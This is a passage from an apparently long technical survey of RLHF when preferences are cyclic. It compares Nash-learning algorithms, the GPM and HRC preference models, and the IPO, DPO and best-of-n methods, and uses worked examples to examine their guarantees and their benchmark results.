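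The regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors and a complexity measure, with no exponential dependence on 1/β. ENPO needs no minimax oracle or preference model, but it assumes that a finite set of policies contains the Nash policy and nearly every intermediate update, and that both optimization problems are solved exactly.

ENPO also needs a huge number of labels. Round t uses on the order of t³ comparisons, so 100 rounds take about 26 million. Since the gap shrinks like 1/√T while the total number of labels grows like T⁴, halving the gap takes about 256 times as many labels. Nan and colleagues say they did not try to optimize the batch size. ENPO shows that the exponential dependence can be avoided, but it is not yet a practical way to save annotators' time.

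A second algorithm, BENPO, again uses the preference model and the minimax oracle, and searches for informative responses to each prompt separately. Its regret is of order d · log(N · T/δ)/β, so it grows slowly, as with greedy sampling, and depends only mildly on β.

| Method | Regret in T | Exponential in 1/β? | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, online | √T | No | Preference model, minimax oracle |
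| Greedy sampling | log T | Yes | Preference model, minimax oracle |
| INPO | Can grow like T for a very long time | Yes | None beyond sampling and policy updates |
| ENPO | √T | No | Exact optimization over policies, t³ labels in round t |
| BENPO | log T | No | Preference model, minimax oracle, search over responses |

To fine-tune Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Nan and colleagues replaced ENPO's exact optimization with approximations that need less compute. They trained the model for three rounds, using 20,000 prompts in each. The best ENPO version reached a length-adjusted win rate of 58.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 53.7% for the best INPO setting they tried and 34.8% for the starting model. At INPO's default step size, ENPO was slightly behind, 52.0% to 53.7%. ENPO did better at larger step sizes, where INPO's win rate collapsed and eventually fell below the starting model's.

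This looks at least as much like a gain in stability as a gain from exploration, and the comparison can't separate the two because the method adds both at once. The training labels also came from a reward model, so the experiment provides little evidence about how exploration helps when preferences are cyclic.

### When the estimated preferences are wrong

The guarantees above concern how fast estimates improve, but a developer who has to stop collecting labels may prefer a policy that does well for every set of preferences compatible with the data. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) formulates this as a game in which the opponent picks both a competing policy and the preference probabilities. The opponent can alter the estimated probabilities only within a budget ρ, which limits the KL divergence between the estimated and altered Bernoulli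 distributions, summed over all pairs.

The budget ρ can be tied to the amount of data. With three responses and n labels per pair, the true probabilities lie within ρ ≈ 3.9/n of the estimates 95% of the time, under a standard large-sample approximation, so a budget of 0.2 corresponds to about 20 labels per pair. Ahmed and colleagues leave the choice of ρ to the developer, who can also set it to allow for differences between annotators and future users.

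Solving this game exactly is hard because the opponent's two choices interact. The algorithm instead adds a weighted penalty for exceeding the budget, which gives four players: the policy, its opponent, the preference probabilities and the penalty weight. After T steps, the averaged policy is within order 1/√T + ρ · γ_min of the best worst-case value, where γ_min is the smallest penalty weight allowed. This bound concerns computation with a finite set of responses and given estimates, so it doesn't determine how many labels to collect.

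The second term can also be large. The proof requires γ_min to be at least 1/(4β), so the term is at least ρ/(4β). With β = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, the values from the first experiment below, this equals 1, which is too large to be useful because win rates range from 0 to 1. A stronger condition removes the term, but a developer would have to check that the condition holds.

That first experiment used 60 artificial prompts with three responses each. Every prompt had a cycle with two large margins and one so small that a slight error would reverse it. Ahmed and colleagues solved the opponent's problem exactly, so the experiment tests the objective and not the four-player algorithm. When they trained and evaluated with the same budget, the robust policy had a better worst-case value than the ordinary Nash policy on all 60 prompts. The average gain was 0.016 for a budget of 0.1 and 0.049 for 0.4.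 But the policy trained with a budget of 0.4 was too cautious when the actual errors were limited to 0.05 or 0.1, and it did worse on average than the ordinary one.

Next they simulated three groups of annotators with different tastes and varied each group's share of the population. The annotators compared eight continuations of each of 8,000 film reviews. The robust policy was at least even with the ordinary one in 77% to 99% of the sampled populations, depending on the settings. This figure counts a win rate of 50.1% the same as one of 80%, so it doesn't measure the size of the robust policy's lead.

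The last test trained a small language model to summarize Reddit posts, using preferences from PairRM, a model that compares two texts directly. Three other language models judged the summaries at two training budgets. They preferred the robust policy's summaries to the baseline's 58% to 73% of the time in five of the six cases, and 49% in the sixth. Only 1.4% of triples in PairRM's preferences were cyclic, so disagreement between judges probably explains more of the gains than cycles do. The robust method also replaced the baseline's fixed rule for generating opponents with a trained opponent, which may account for part of the difference.

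## Fitting a model that can represent cycles

Greedy sampling and several other methods in the previous section fit a preference model to the labels and then solve the game it defines. The preference model can be a table of win rates when there are only a handful of responses, but for a language model's responses, developers train a neural network to predict the winner of pairs it has never seen. To represent cycles, the network must predict winners without reducing each response to a single score.

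There are three main designs. A pairwise classifier reads both responses together. The General Preference Model (GPM) turns each response into a vector, a short list of numbers, and computes the preference from the two vectors. The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) adds an ordinary score to GPM's calculation.

### Reading both responses together

PairRM, which Jiang and colleagues released in 2023, is a typical pairwise classifier. It joins the prompt and the two responses into one text, separated by markers, and its last layer predicts which response people prefer. Munos and colleagues suggest starting from a language model that can already answer questions such as "which of these two summaries is better?" and training it further on human labels.

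This design does not force the predictions to be transitive. It also lets the network compare details directly. If two summaries differ only in a date, the network receives both dates together, whereas a model that reads the responses separately has to encode the date whether or not it turns out to matter.

A pairwise preference model needs one call per pair to compare K responses with one another, or K(K − 1)/2 calls in all, while a reward model needs one call per response. The difference matters most when a developer ranks many candidates for the same prompt, and less if training compares each new response with only one or two others.

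Pairwise classifiers are also sensitive to order. Language models process text from left to right, so swapping the responses changes the calculation, and the two predicted probabilities need not sum to 1. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* notes that shuffling the order during training reduces the problem but leaves the output highly asymmetric. Averaging over both orders, as with the language-model judges in the section on checking for cycles, removes it. If f(y, y') is the log odds that the network gives to y when y comes first, then

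s(y, y') = [f(y, y') − f(y', y)] / 2

changes sign when the responses swap places. A network that gives the first response an 80% chance in either order then predicts an even contest, as it should. The cost is twice as many calls.

### One vector per response

GPM reads each response once, together with the prompt, and gives it a vector of 2k numbers. These form k pairs, and each pair is a point in a plane. With a single plane, let response i have the coordinates (a_i, b_i). The predicted log odds that i beats j are

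s(i, j) = a_i · b_j − b_i · a_j

and P(i ≻ j) = σ(s(i, j)). With more planes, GPM adds up the results, giving each plane a non-negative weight that depends on the prompt. Comparing K responses takes K calls to the network, and the remaining arithmetic costs almost nothing.

The formula rotates the first vector by a quarter-turn, from (a_i, b_i) to (−b_i, a_i), and multiplies it coordinate by coordinate with the second. Swapping the responses gives

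s(j, i) = a_j · b_i − b_j · a_i = −s(i, j)

so the two probabilities always sum to 1, and a response has an even chance against itself. This property is called antisymmetry or skew-symmetry. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that any linear operation with this property that also preserves the length of vectors must be a set of such quarter-turns, apart from the choice of axes. The idea is older than language models. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Peter Fishburn's work on utility theory in the early 1980s.

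The Bradley-Terry model is a special case. If every response has the coordinates (r_i, 1), where r_i is its score, then

s(i, j) = r_i · 1 − 1 · r_j = r_i − r_j

All the responses then lie on a straight line that passes to one side of the origin. To get a cycle, the points have to surround the origin. A response at distance L_i from the origin and angle θ_i has the coordinates (L_i cos θ_i, L_i sin θ_i), so the formula becomes

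s(i, j) = L_i · L_j · sin(θ_j − θ_i)

Each response therefore beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. Three responses spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 have these coordinates:

| Response | Angle | Coordinates | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) | B |
| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.866) | C |
| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.866) | A |

For A against B, the score is 1 · 0.866 − 0 · (−0.5) = 0.866, and the other two steps around the circle give the same result. Each response therefore beats the next with probability 0.70. Weighting the plane by 0.8 lowers the score to 0.693, or log 2, which gives the 2/3 probabilities of the three judges in the first section.

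In practice, GPM scales every vector to length 1 to keep training stable. This alone would prevent a plane with a weight of 1 from predicting a probability above 73%, so training also divides the scores by 0.1. With unit length, vectors in a single plane can no longer lie on a straight line, so the model only approximates Bradley-Terry, most closely when the vectors' angles are close together. Adding a second plane allows the model to represent Bradley-Terry exactly. Each response gets a point (c_i, 0) in that plane, with c_i chosen to bring the full vector to length 1. These points all lie in the same direction, so they don't affect any score.

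### What a GPM can represent

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that GPM can reproduce any finite table of log odds, provided that the table is antisymmetric and the vectors have enough dimensions. The proof gives response i its own plane. In plane l, its first coordinate is 1 if l = i and 0 otherwise, and its second coordinate is ½ · s(l, i). When i meets j, only planes i and j contribute, and the result is

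½ · s(i, j) − ½ · s(j, i) = s(i, j)

This construction uses as many planes as there are responses. A second theorem in the paper shows that half as many are enough when the number of responses is even. GPM's win probabilities can approach 0 and 1 but never reach them.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a GPM can predict preferences about new responses, because the vectors in its proof only store the table. A real GPM has a fixed number of planes and has to cover every response a language model might produce.

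Umer and colleagues, who train policies with GPM, got the best results with three planes when the preference data came from Skywork-Reward, a public collection of about 80,000 comparisons. They think the best number of planes depends on the data. They describe the three planes as roughly separating helpfulness from verbosity, factual accuracy from fluency, and safety from directness. These labels are somewhat uncertain, because if two planes have equal weight, one can mix their coordinates in many ways without changing any prediction.

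### An option that beats the whole cycle

A single plane cannot represent some ordinary preferences. In the four-option matrix from the section on targets, A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat D. The three vectors in the cycle surround the origin, so wherever D is placed, at least one of them is less than half a turn ahead of D and loses to it. For the same reason, a single plane cannot represent a response that beats all three.

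Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that GPM needs at least two planes to represent a cycle together with a response that beats every member of it, and they base their case for HRC on this result. Two planes are enough for their example. The members of the cycle lie around a circle in the first plane and share one point in the second. The dominant response is at the origin of the first plane and a quarter-turn behind them in the second, so it beats each of them with the same score.

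Their second claim is that no fixed number of planes is enough for every cycle, but their proof shows less than this. It places the cycle on an identical circle in every plane and shows that no response can then beat every member of the cycle. GPM could instead represent the same cycle in one plane and leave the other planes free.

There is still a real limit if the model has to match exact probabilities. Take five responses, each of which beats two of the others and loses to two, always with the same log odds:

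1. Matching this table exactly takes two full planes, so the five vectors span all four dimensions.
2. Each response's scores against the five sum to zero. The sum of the five vectors therefore scores zero against every one of them, which is possible only if that sum is the zero vector.
3. The scores of any sixth response against the five must then also sum to zero, so it can't beat them all.

Adding a third plane solves the problem. Giving up the exact probabilities also solves it, because a single plane can represent which response beats which among the five, leaving the other plane for the dominant response.

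HRC avoids the difficulty by adding a score r to GPM's product:

s(i, j) = r_i − r_j + (GPM's product for i and j)

Because the vectors have unit length, the product can't exceed a fixed size, and a large enough score lets one response beat all the others. (HRC clips its scores to a fixed range for stability, so the range must be wide enough.) If the vectors may have any length, HRC with one plane fits the four-option matrix exactly:

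| Response | Score | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | (1, 0) |
| B | 0 | (0, 0.41) |
| C | 0 | (−2.09, −1.39) |
| D | −0.62 | (1.04, −0.42) |

In the plane, D beats A with a score of 0.42. After D's penalty of 0.62, D loses by 0.20, which corresponds to the 55% in the matrix.

An unrestricted GPM with one more plane can represent anything an HRC can, because the extra plane can represent the HRC's score, which is a Bradley-Terry model. The argument for HRC is that a ranking is easier to learn when the model has a separate component for it.

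### Is the second part really cyclic?

Huang and colleagues describe the two parts of HRC as the transitive and cyclic components of the preferences. As with the Hodge decomposition in the section on checking for cycles, such a split requires the cyclic part to average to zero for each response. The score then fully captures how well a response does on average. GPM's product meets this condition if the vectors average to zero, which would follow from Huang and colleagues' assumption that the vectors spread evenly in all directions.

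Huang and colleagues' own check contradicts this. They trained an HRC with one plane on Skywork-Reward, starting from Gemma-2B, a small Google language model. The average vector was about (0.13, −0.51), which has length 0.53. Vectors spread evenly over half a circle, where no cycle is possible, would have an average of length 0.64. The 0.53 average pools many prompts, so it doesn't show how the responses to any one prompt are arranged, but the model's second part clearly isn't purely cyclic. Huang and colleagues accept that it may represent some of the ranking.

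This makes the two parts misleading to read separately, though it doesn't make the predictions worse. A developer can correct the split after training by subtracting the average vector from every response's vector and adding to each response's score the product of its vector with that average. The predicted preferences stay the same, and the second part averages to zero. The average should come from responses to the same prompt, drawn from whatever distribution the developer cares about, because the split changes with that distribution.

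### Accuracy on constructed cycles

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* compared GPM with a Bradley-Terry model, both starting from Gemma-2B, on the four sets of artificial cycles from UltraFeedback. GPM predicted 100% of the preferences correctly on every set. The Bradley-Terry model predicted 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9% correctly.

The paper likens the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing, which slightly understates three of them. Any ranking of three responses in a cycle gets at most two of the three pairs right, so a score model can reach at most 67%, and a result of 62% is close to that. The sets are also small, and training went over them 50 times. The experiment shows that GPM can learn cycles deliberately built into the data, as the theory suggested.

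Huang and colleagues made the task harder by adding a fourth response that beats the three in the cycle. Accuracy first rose from 50% to 75%, which is what a model gets if it is right about the three pairs with the dominant response and guesses the rest. It then rose towards 100% as the model learned the cycle. HRC reached 75% sooner than a GPM with two planes and ended with higher accuracy. A GPM with one plane didn't learn the cycle, as the geometry predicts. Two planes are enough to represent both the cycle and the dominant response, so HRC's lead over the two-plane GPM supports the claim that a separate score makes learning easier.

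### Accuracy on general benchmarks

The differences are much smaller on data that was not built to contain cycles. Huang and colleagues trained all three types of model on Skywork-Reward and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four responses. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over the benchmark's six categories for models trained from Gemma-2B and the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

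| Preference model | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| GPM, one plane | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| GPM, two planes | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| HRC, one plane and a score | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| HRC, two planes and a score | 57.12 | 70.67 |

GPM has no consistent advantage over Bradley-Terry. HRC comes first with both base models, by 1.23 and 0.85 points over the best alternative, but differences of this size could easily be noise. The category percentages imply how many prompts each category has, and with those numbers each Llama average has a standard error of about 1.2 points. (Testing the models on the same prompts makes the differences between them somewhat more reliable than that.)

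Huang and colleagues emphasize the Ties category, which contains prompts with several equally good answers. With Llama, HRC scored 74.51% in this category and Bradley-Terry scored 73.53%. All the percentages in the category are multiples of 1/102, so the gap appears to be a single prompt. In mathematics, Bradley-Terry scored three to four points higher than HRC.

The ablations, in which Huang and colleagues removed parts of HRC, support the same conclusion. Letting the vectors have any length raised the accuracy of the two-plane Llama version from 70.67% to 71.25%, which is higher than either complete version of HRC. With one plane, the same change lowered accuracy by nearly one percentage point.

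*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reported an earlier and more impressive result for GPM on the original RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two responses. With Gemma-2B, GPM scored up to 7.4 points higher than Bradley-Terry. This gain also shrank when Huang and colleagues later retrained both models on a version of the same data collection.

| Base model and preference model | *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* | Huang and colleagues |
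|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Bradley-Terry | 74.85 | 79.76 |
| Gemma-2B, GPM with one plane | 80.33 | 80.99 |
| Gemma-2B, GPM with two planes | 80.43 | 80.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Bradley-Terry | 90.56 | 90.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPM with one plane | 91.37 | 91.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPM with two planes | 91.60 | 91.08 |

GPM scored about the same both times, but the Gemma Bradley-Terry model improved by almost five points. Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from a weak baseline.

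Neither benchmark can provide much evidence about cycles. RewardBench 2 marks the acceptable answers to each prompt and checks that the model prefers them to the bad ones. It doesn't compare the bad answers with one another. A Bradley-Terry model could therefore get a perfect result by giving every acceptable answer a high score and every bad one a low score. If GPM or HRC does better, it is probably because it is easier to train or generalizes better, which is useful but unrelated to intransitivity. Testing whether a model captures cycles would require human labels of the kind described in the section on checking for cycles.

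### Does the model depend on who wrote the responses?

Munos and colleagues give another reason to prefer a model that takes two responses as input. They argue that its predictions, unlike the reward model's ranking in the first section, essentially don't depend on which responses were sampled.

The argument works one pair at a time. Suppose a pair appears n times in the data, judges prefer the first response with probability P, and the model predicts p. The expected loss from this pair is

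−n · [P · log p + (1 − P) · log(1 − p)]

This is smallest at p = P, whatever n is. If the model can set each pair's prediction independently, sampling one pair more often doesn't change the best prediction for any pair. But in a Bradley-Terry model each score affects many pairs, so improving the fit on one pair can worsen it on another, and the best scores depend on how often each pair is sampled.

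The model's flexibility therefore protects it, since taking two inputs is not enough on its own. A reward model that fits every pair exactly is protected too, as the first section noted. A preference model that can't fit every pair has the same problem as a reward model that can't. For example, a GPM with one plane must get some contests in the four-option matrix wrong, and which ones it gets wrong depends on how often each contest appears in the data.

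Large networks have the same problem when they fail to distinguish between responses. Suppose two summaries differ only in a date, and the network treats them as identical. Judges prefer the one with the correct date to a third summary 90% of the time, and the one with the wrong date 30% of the time. The best prediction for both is the average of these rates, weighted by how often each summary appears. The network predicts 84% if 90% of the sampled summaries have the correct date, but 36% if only 10% do, so the third summary is then predicted to win.

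Rare responses are a bigger problem because the argument requires unlimited data for every pair. If two responses each make up 0.1% of independent samples, each appears in about one comparison in 500, but they are compared with each other only about once in 500,000. A reward model can still compare them through their results against more common responses. A pairwise classifier has no such built-in link and relies on what the network has learned from similar pairs, so it can depend more on the sampling policy than a reward model does. GPM and HRC fall in between, since a response's vector is the same whichever response it is compared with.

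During training, a policy moves towards responses that the reference policy rarely produced. In a game, its opponent does too, so the preference model increasingly has to compare two unusual responses. Good accuracy on the original data is weak evidence of good accuracy on these pairs. A developer can check by having people compare responses from the partly trained policy and measuring the preference model's accuracy on those pairs alone. If accuracy has dropped, the developer can add the new labels to the data for the next round of fitting.

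## Training a policy to beat a fixed reference policy

The simplest way to train a policy without a reward is to keep the opponent fixed, which also spares the preference model some of the unusual pairs. The developer picks a policy μ, often the model as it stood before preference training, and trains a new policy π to win as many comparisons against it as possible. A KL penalty again holds the new policy near the reference policy:

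maximize over π: P(π ≻ μ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

μ and π_ref have different roles even when they are the same model. Responses from μ are the ones to beat, while the penalty measures distance from π_ref.

### The best reply under a penalty

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this is ordinary reward maximization with P(y ≻ μ) as the reward, the chance that y beats a response drawn from μ. This is the Borda score of y against μ. It exists whether or not the preferences contain cycles, so the objective doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption. The solution is

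π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(P(y ≻ μ)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve this equation for P(y ≻ μ) and put the result into the objective. For each prompt, the objective becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π = π*.

In the four-option matrix from the section on targets, A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat D. If the opponent and the reference policy both produce the four responses equally often, the average win rates against the opponent are 0.4625 for A, 0.5375 for B, 0.6375 for C and 0.3625 for D, counting each response as winning half the time against itself. With β set to 0.1, the best policy chooses A with probability 0.11, B with 0.23, C with 0.62 and D with 0.04. This policy beats the opponent 58% of the time, but a policy that always answers B beats this best policy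 62% of the time.

### Identity Preference Optimization

Reinforcement learning could maximize this objective directly, but Azar and colleagues also derive a loss that a developer can minimize on a fixed set of labels. They call the method Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). Write g(y) for log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], which measures how much training has raised the probability of y. Z cancels when two responses are compared, so the best policy satisfies

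g(y) − g(y') = [P(y ≻ μ) − P(y' ≻ μ)] / β

for every pair. Least squares could fit this equation, but it would need an estimate of every response's average win rate. IPO replaces the right-hand side with 1/β if the judge preferred y and 0 otherwise.

For a single pair, this target is wrong, because its average is P(y ≻ y')/β. The errors cancel over the whole dataset if both responses are independent draws from μ. Expanding the two squared losses shows that they can differ, apart from constants, only in the average of the target times g(y) − g(y'). Leaving out the factor 1/β, the single-label target gives

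average of g(y) · P(y ≻ μ) − average of g(y') · (1 − P(y' ≻ μ)) = average of g(y) · (2P(y ≻ μ) − 1)

The original target gives the same result, because P(y ≻ μ) averages 1/2 when y also comes from μ. Using each label in both orders then simplifies the loss to

loss = Σ [g(y⁺) − g(y⁻) − 1/(2β)]²

where y⁺ is again the preferred response. With β = 0.1 the target gap is 5, so each label pulls towards multiplying the odds of the winner over the loser by about 148. Judges who disagree pull in opposite directions, and labels on other pairs also affect the result. In the four-option matrix, 70% of judges prefer B to C, but IPO still raises C more than B because C has the higher average win rate. IPO therefore accepts cyclic data, but its result is a ranking by average win rate.

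The derivation also assumes that μ and π_ref can produce the same responses. If μ never produces a response, the loss doesn't determine that response's probability. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the related objection that the loss controls the ratio between two responses but not how far each one moves from the reference policy. Both responses could lose probability to texts outside the data without changing the loss.

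The target gap is also finite, and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that it may be too small to reverse the reference policy's ranking. If the reference policy produces the loser 1,000 times as often as the winner, multiplying the winner-to-loser odds by 148 still leaves the loser almost seven times as likely. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the reference, so zero loss doesn't guarantee that the policy makes the winner more likely than the loser.

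### Nearly unanimous labels

In the same notation, DPO minimizes

loss = −Σ log σ(β · [g(y⁺) − g(y⁻)])

IPO and DPO differ most when almost all judges agree. Suppose there are only two responses, the reference policy and the opponent each produce both equally often, and a share p of judges prefers the first. IPO gives the first response a probability of σ((2p − 1)/(2β)), while DPO gives it σ(log(p/(1 − p))/β). The table shows both for β = 1.

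| Judges who prefer the first response | Its probability under DPO | Its probability under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.600 | 0.525 |
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.599 |
| 99% | 0.990 | 0.620 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.622 |

When the judges unanimously prefer the first response, DPO gives it a probability of 1 for any β, because the log odds of the preference are infinite. IPO's reward can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty still has an effect. Raising β to 10 lowers IPO's probability for the first response to 0.51 but leaves DPO's at 1.

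Labels are often unanimous in real data because many datasets have only one per pair. Even with three labels per pair, a response that 80% of judges prefer wins all three about half the time. Azar and colleagues argue that standard RLHF partly avoids the problem because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularize. Developers can stop training early, but then the stopping time controls the distance from the reference policy as much as β does.

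Azar and colleagues confirmed this with three responses and one label per pair. When the labels formed a consistent ranking, DPO converged to always giving the top response, however strong the penalty. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as the penalty grew. They set aside the case where the three labels form a cycle, in which both losses are, by symmetry, smallest at the reference policy. In general, DPO's solution is finite if a chain of wins links every response to every other, so cycles in the data can prevent DPO from converging to a single response.

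Azar and colleagues also give an example with four responses, three of which form a cycle, where IPO and DPO favour different responses at β = 0.1. IPO's choice beats each of the others 75% of the time and has a win rate of 0.69 against an even mix of all four, while DPO's choice has a win rate of 0.50. This is hard to reconcile with the Borda theorem in the first section, which implies that DPO trained to its optimum on evenly sampled pairs would choose the same response as IPO, so the difference probably comes from the sampling or from unfinished training.

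The theorem also implies that switching from DPO to IPO doesn't solve the problem of cycles. On the four-option matrix, DPO with β = 0.1 gives C a probability of 0.99. With β = 0.4, the probabilities are 0.10 for A, 0.22 for B, 0.65 for C and 0.03 for D, which is close to IPO's result with β = 0.1.

### What happens when the opponent changes

In the next table, the reference policy is still uniform and β is still 0.1, but the opponent always gives the same response.

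| Opponent | Best single reply | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always D | C, which wins 95% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Always C | B, which wins 70% | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Always B | A, which wins 60% | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Always A | C, which wins 80% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.03 |

Although C beats D 95% of the time, the policy trained against B produces D more often than C, because D is more likely to beat B.

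This dependence remains even when the majority ranking is transitive. In the first section's example with five judges, A beats B and C with probability 0.6 each, and B always beats C. The policy ranks A first only if C makes up less than a fifth of the opponent's responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fixed opponent makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first for every set of preferences that has one. For any particular set, some opponent does lead IPO to rank the winner first, for example one that favours the stronger responses. But constructing such an opponent requires already knowing a good deal about the preferences.

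The ranking is the same for every opponent if the preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the condition from the section on checking for cycles. A higher-ranked response then does at least as well against every opponent, and therefore against any mix of opponents. The Bradley-Terry model meets this condition.

The choice of opponent affects how strongly the policy separates good responses. Suppose a Bradley-Terry model gives A, B and C scores of 4, 3 and 0. Against C, A wins 98.2% of the time and B wins 95.3%, so with β = 0.1 training multiplies the odds of A over B by only 1.3. Against B, A wins 73% of the time and B wins 50%, so the odds are multiplied by 10. Training against a weak opponent therefore does little to separate two good responses. However, Chen and colleagues prove that a stronger opponent can reduce the policy's variety, because sampling more of the top responses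 can concentrate the policy on a few of them.

### The case for judging policies by win rate

Win rates, whether from human raters or from a judge model, are a standard way to evaluate a model after preference training, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that preference data support no other kind of evaluation unless one adds further assumptions. They require two properties:

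- For a fixed prompt and a fixed pair of responses, the result must increase with the probability that judges prefer the model's response.
- The evaluation must weight cases by how often they occur. If a model behaves like one policy half the time and like another the other half, its result must be the average of theirs. The same applies to mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

Every policy is a mixture of fixed responses, so the only measures with both properties are averages, over prompts and both policies' responses, of an increasing function of the preference probability. When that function is the probability itself, the average is the ordinary win rate.

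The argument is sound, but it doesn't specify which opponent to use, and that choice matters when preferences are cyclic. In the four-option matrix, C has the highest win rate against an even mix but loses to B. The averaging condition also rules out measuring a policy by its win rate against its strongest opponent, which the von Neumann winner maximizes. A developer who expects opponents to adapt has a good reason to reject the condition.

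Zhang and Ranganath count RLHF as win-rate optimization because, if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the average reward equals the average log odds of winning plus a constant. They also count Nash learning, where the opponent maximizes its own win rate. They exclude DPO, IPO and supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses because a lower loss in these methods doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. For example, a policy can improve on the pairs in the dataset while moving probability to bad responses outside it. IPO's optimum does maximize the penalized win rate, but of two partly trained policies, the one with the lower loss can have the lower win rate, so Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing between them by measured win rate.

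### Difficulty of optimization

Directly optimizing the win rate often worked badly in Zhang and Ranganath's experiments. They trained Pythia-2.8b, a small open language model, on two datasets. A judge model labelled all the pairs and scored the results, so the true preferences were known. The reinforcement learning runs differed in the increasing function, the penalty strength and the source of the preference probabilities, which was either the judge or a model fitted to its labels.

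Win rates over the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%. Neither a weaker penalty nor access to the judge's own probabilities reliably helped, though in theory both should. In one setting on HH-RLHF, a run with the judge's probabilities reached 42%, while one with a fitted reward model reached 70%. Another run used the judge's probabilities to optimize the plain win rate with β = 1 and reached 45%. The starting model would have scored 50% against itself and incurred no penalty, so training made the policy worse by its own objective.

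The final training loss predicted the win rate much better than the choice of function, penalty or preference source did. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO with a strong penalty performed about as well as theory predicted, but RLHF did much worse than predicted. This is good evidence that a better objective can give a worse policy if it is harder to optimize. The size of the effect for current models is less clear, because the experiments used one small model and one reinforcement learning algorithm.

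### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling avoids this optimization by drawing n responses from the reference policy and returning the best one. If the judge has a consistent ranking and identical responses are rare enough to ignore, the selected response beats one further draw from the reference policy with probability n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best. Under the same assumptions, the KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n.

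For n = 4, this gives a win rate of 80% and a divergence of 0.64. No policy with the same divergence can win more than about 80.4% of the time, so best-of-4 is almost optimal here. Zhang and Ranganath cite a 2024 result by Gui and colleagues that best-of-n and RLHF offer similar trade-offs between win rate and divergence. However, best-of-n requires the system to generate n responses for every answer, unless the developer trains a policy to imitate the selected ones.

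With n = 2, the method works for any preferences, because the judge only has to compare two responses. It produces y with probability

2 · π_ref(y|x) · P(y ≻ π_ref)

The win rate against the reference policy is therefore 1/2 plus twice the variance of P(y ≻ π_ref). Zhang and Ranganath prove this formula for supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses, which has the same target. The win rate is 67% with a consistent ranking and 52% on the four-option matrix. For the three judges' cycle with equal shares, it is 50% because each response wins half its comparisons on average.

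With three or more candidates, preferences can form a cycle, so there may be no candidate that beats all the others. The winner of a knockout tournament can then depend on which pair meets first. Suppose the candidates are A, B and C from the four-option matrix, and the majority decides each contest. C wins the tournament if A and B meet first, but A wins if B and C meet first. The developer can instead keep the candidate with the highest average win rate against the reference policy. The choice then doesn't depend on the order of contests, but this method favours C for the same reason IPO does.

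### When a fixed opponent is enough

Strong stochastic transitivity is the clearest case in which a fixed opponent is enough, since every opponent leads to the same ranking. The penalty can also make the choice of opponent unimportant. The equilibrium of the regularized game has the same form as the best reply, with P(y ≻ π) in place of P(y ≻ μ). If μ is the reference policy and the penalty keeps π close to it, the two expressions are nearly equal. On the four-option matrix with β = 1, the two solutions differ by at most half a percentage point in any probability. With β = 0.1, the equilibrium gives B a probability of 0.45 and C 0.29, while the best reply to the reference policy gives them 0.23 and 0.62.

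A fixed opponent is also right if the developer has only one rival to beat, such as an existing product that won't change in response. μ should then be the rival, even if π_ref is the developer's own earlier model. IPO would need labeled pairs in which both responses come from the rival, whereas reinforcement learning can compare the new policy's responses with the rival's directly.

Outside these cases, a policy can do well against the reference policy and badly against other policies. The table compares five policies on the four-option matrix, with the same uniform reference policy as before. Best-of-4 selects by average win rate.

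| Policy | A | B | C | D | Win rate against the reference policy | Win rate against always B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann winner | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| IPO, β = 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 58.5% | 38.4% |
| DPO, β = 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 58.9% | 37.9% |
| Best-of-4 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 60.1% | 36.9% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 63.6% | 30.3% |

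As the win rate against the reference policy rises, the win rate against B falls. A developer who tracked only the win rate against the reference policy would choose the last row.

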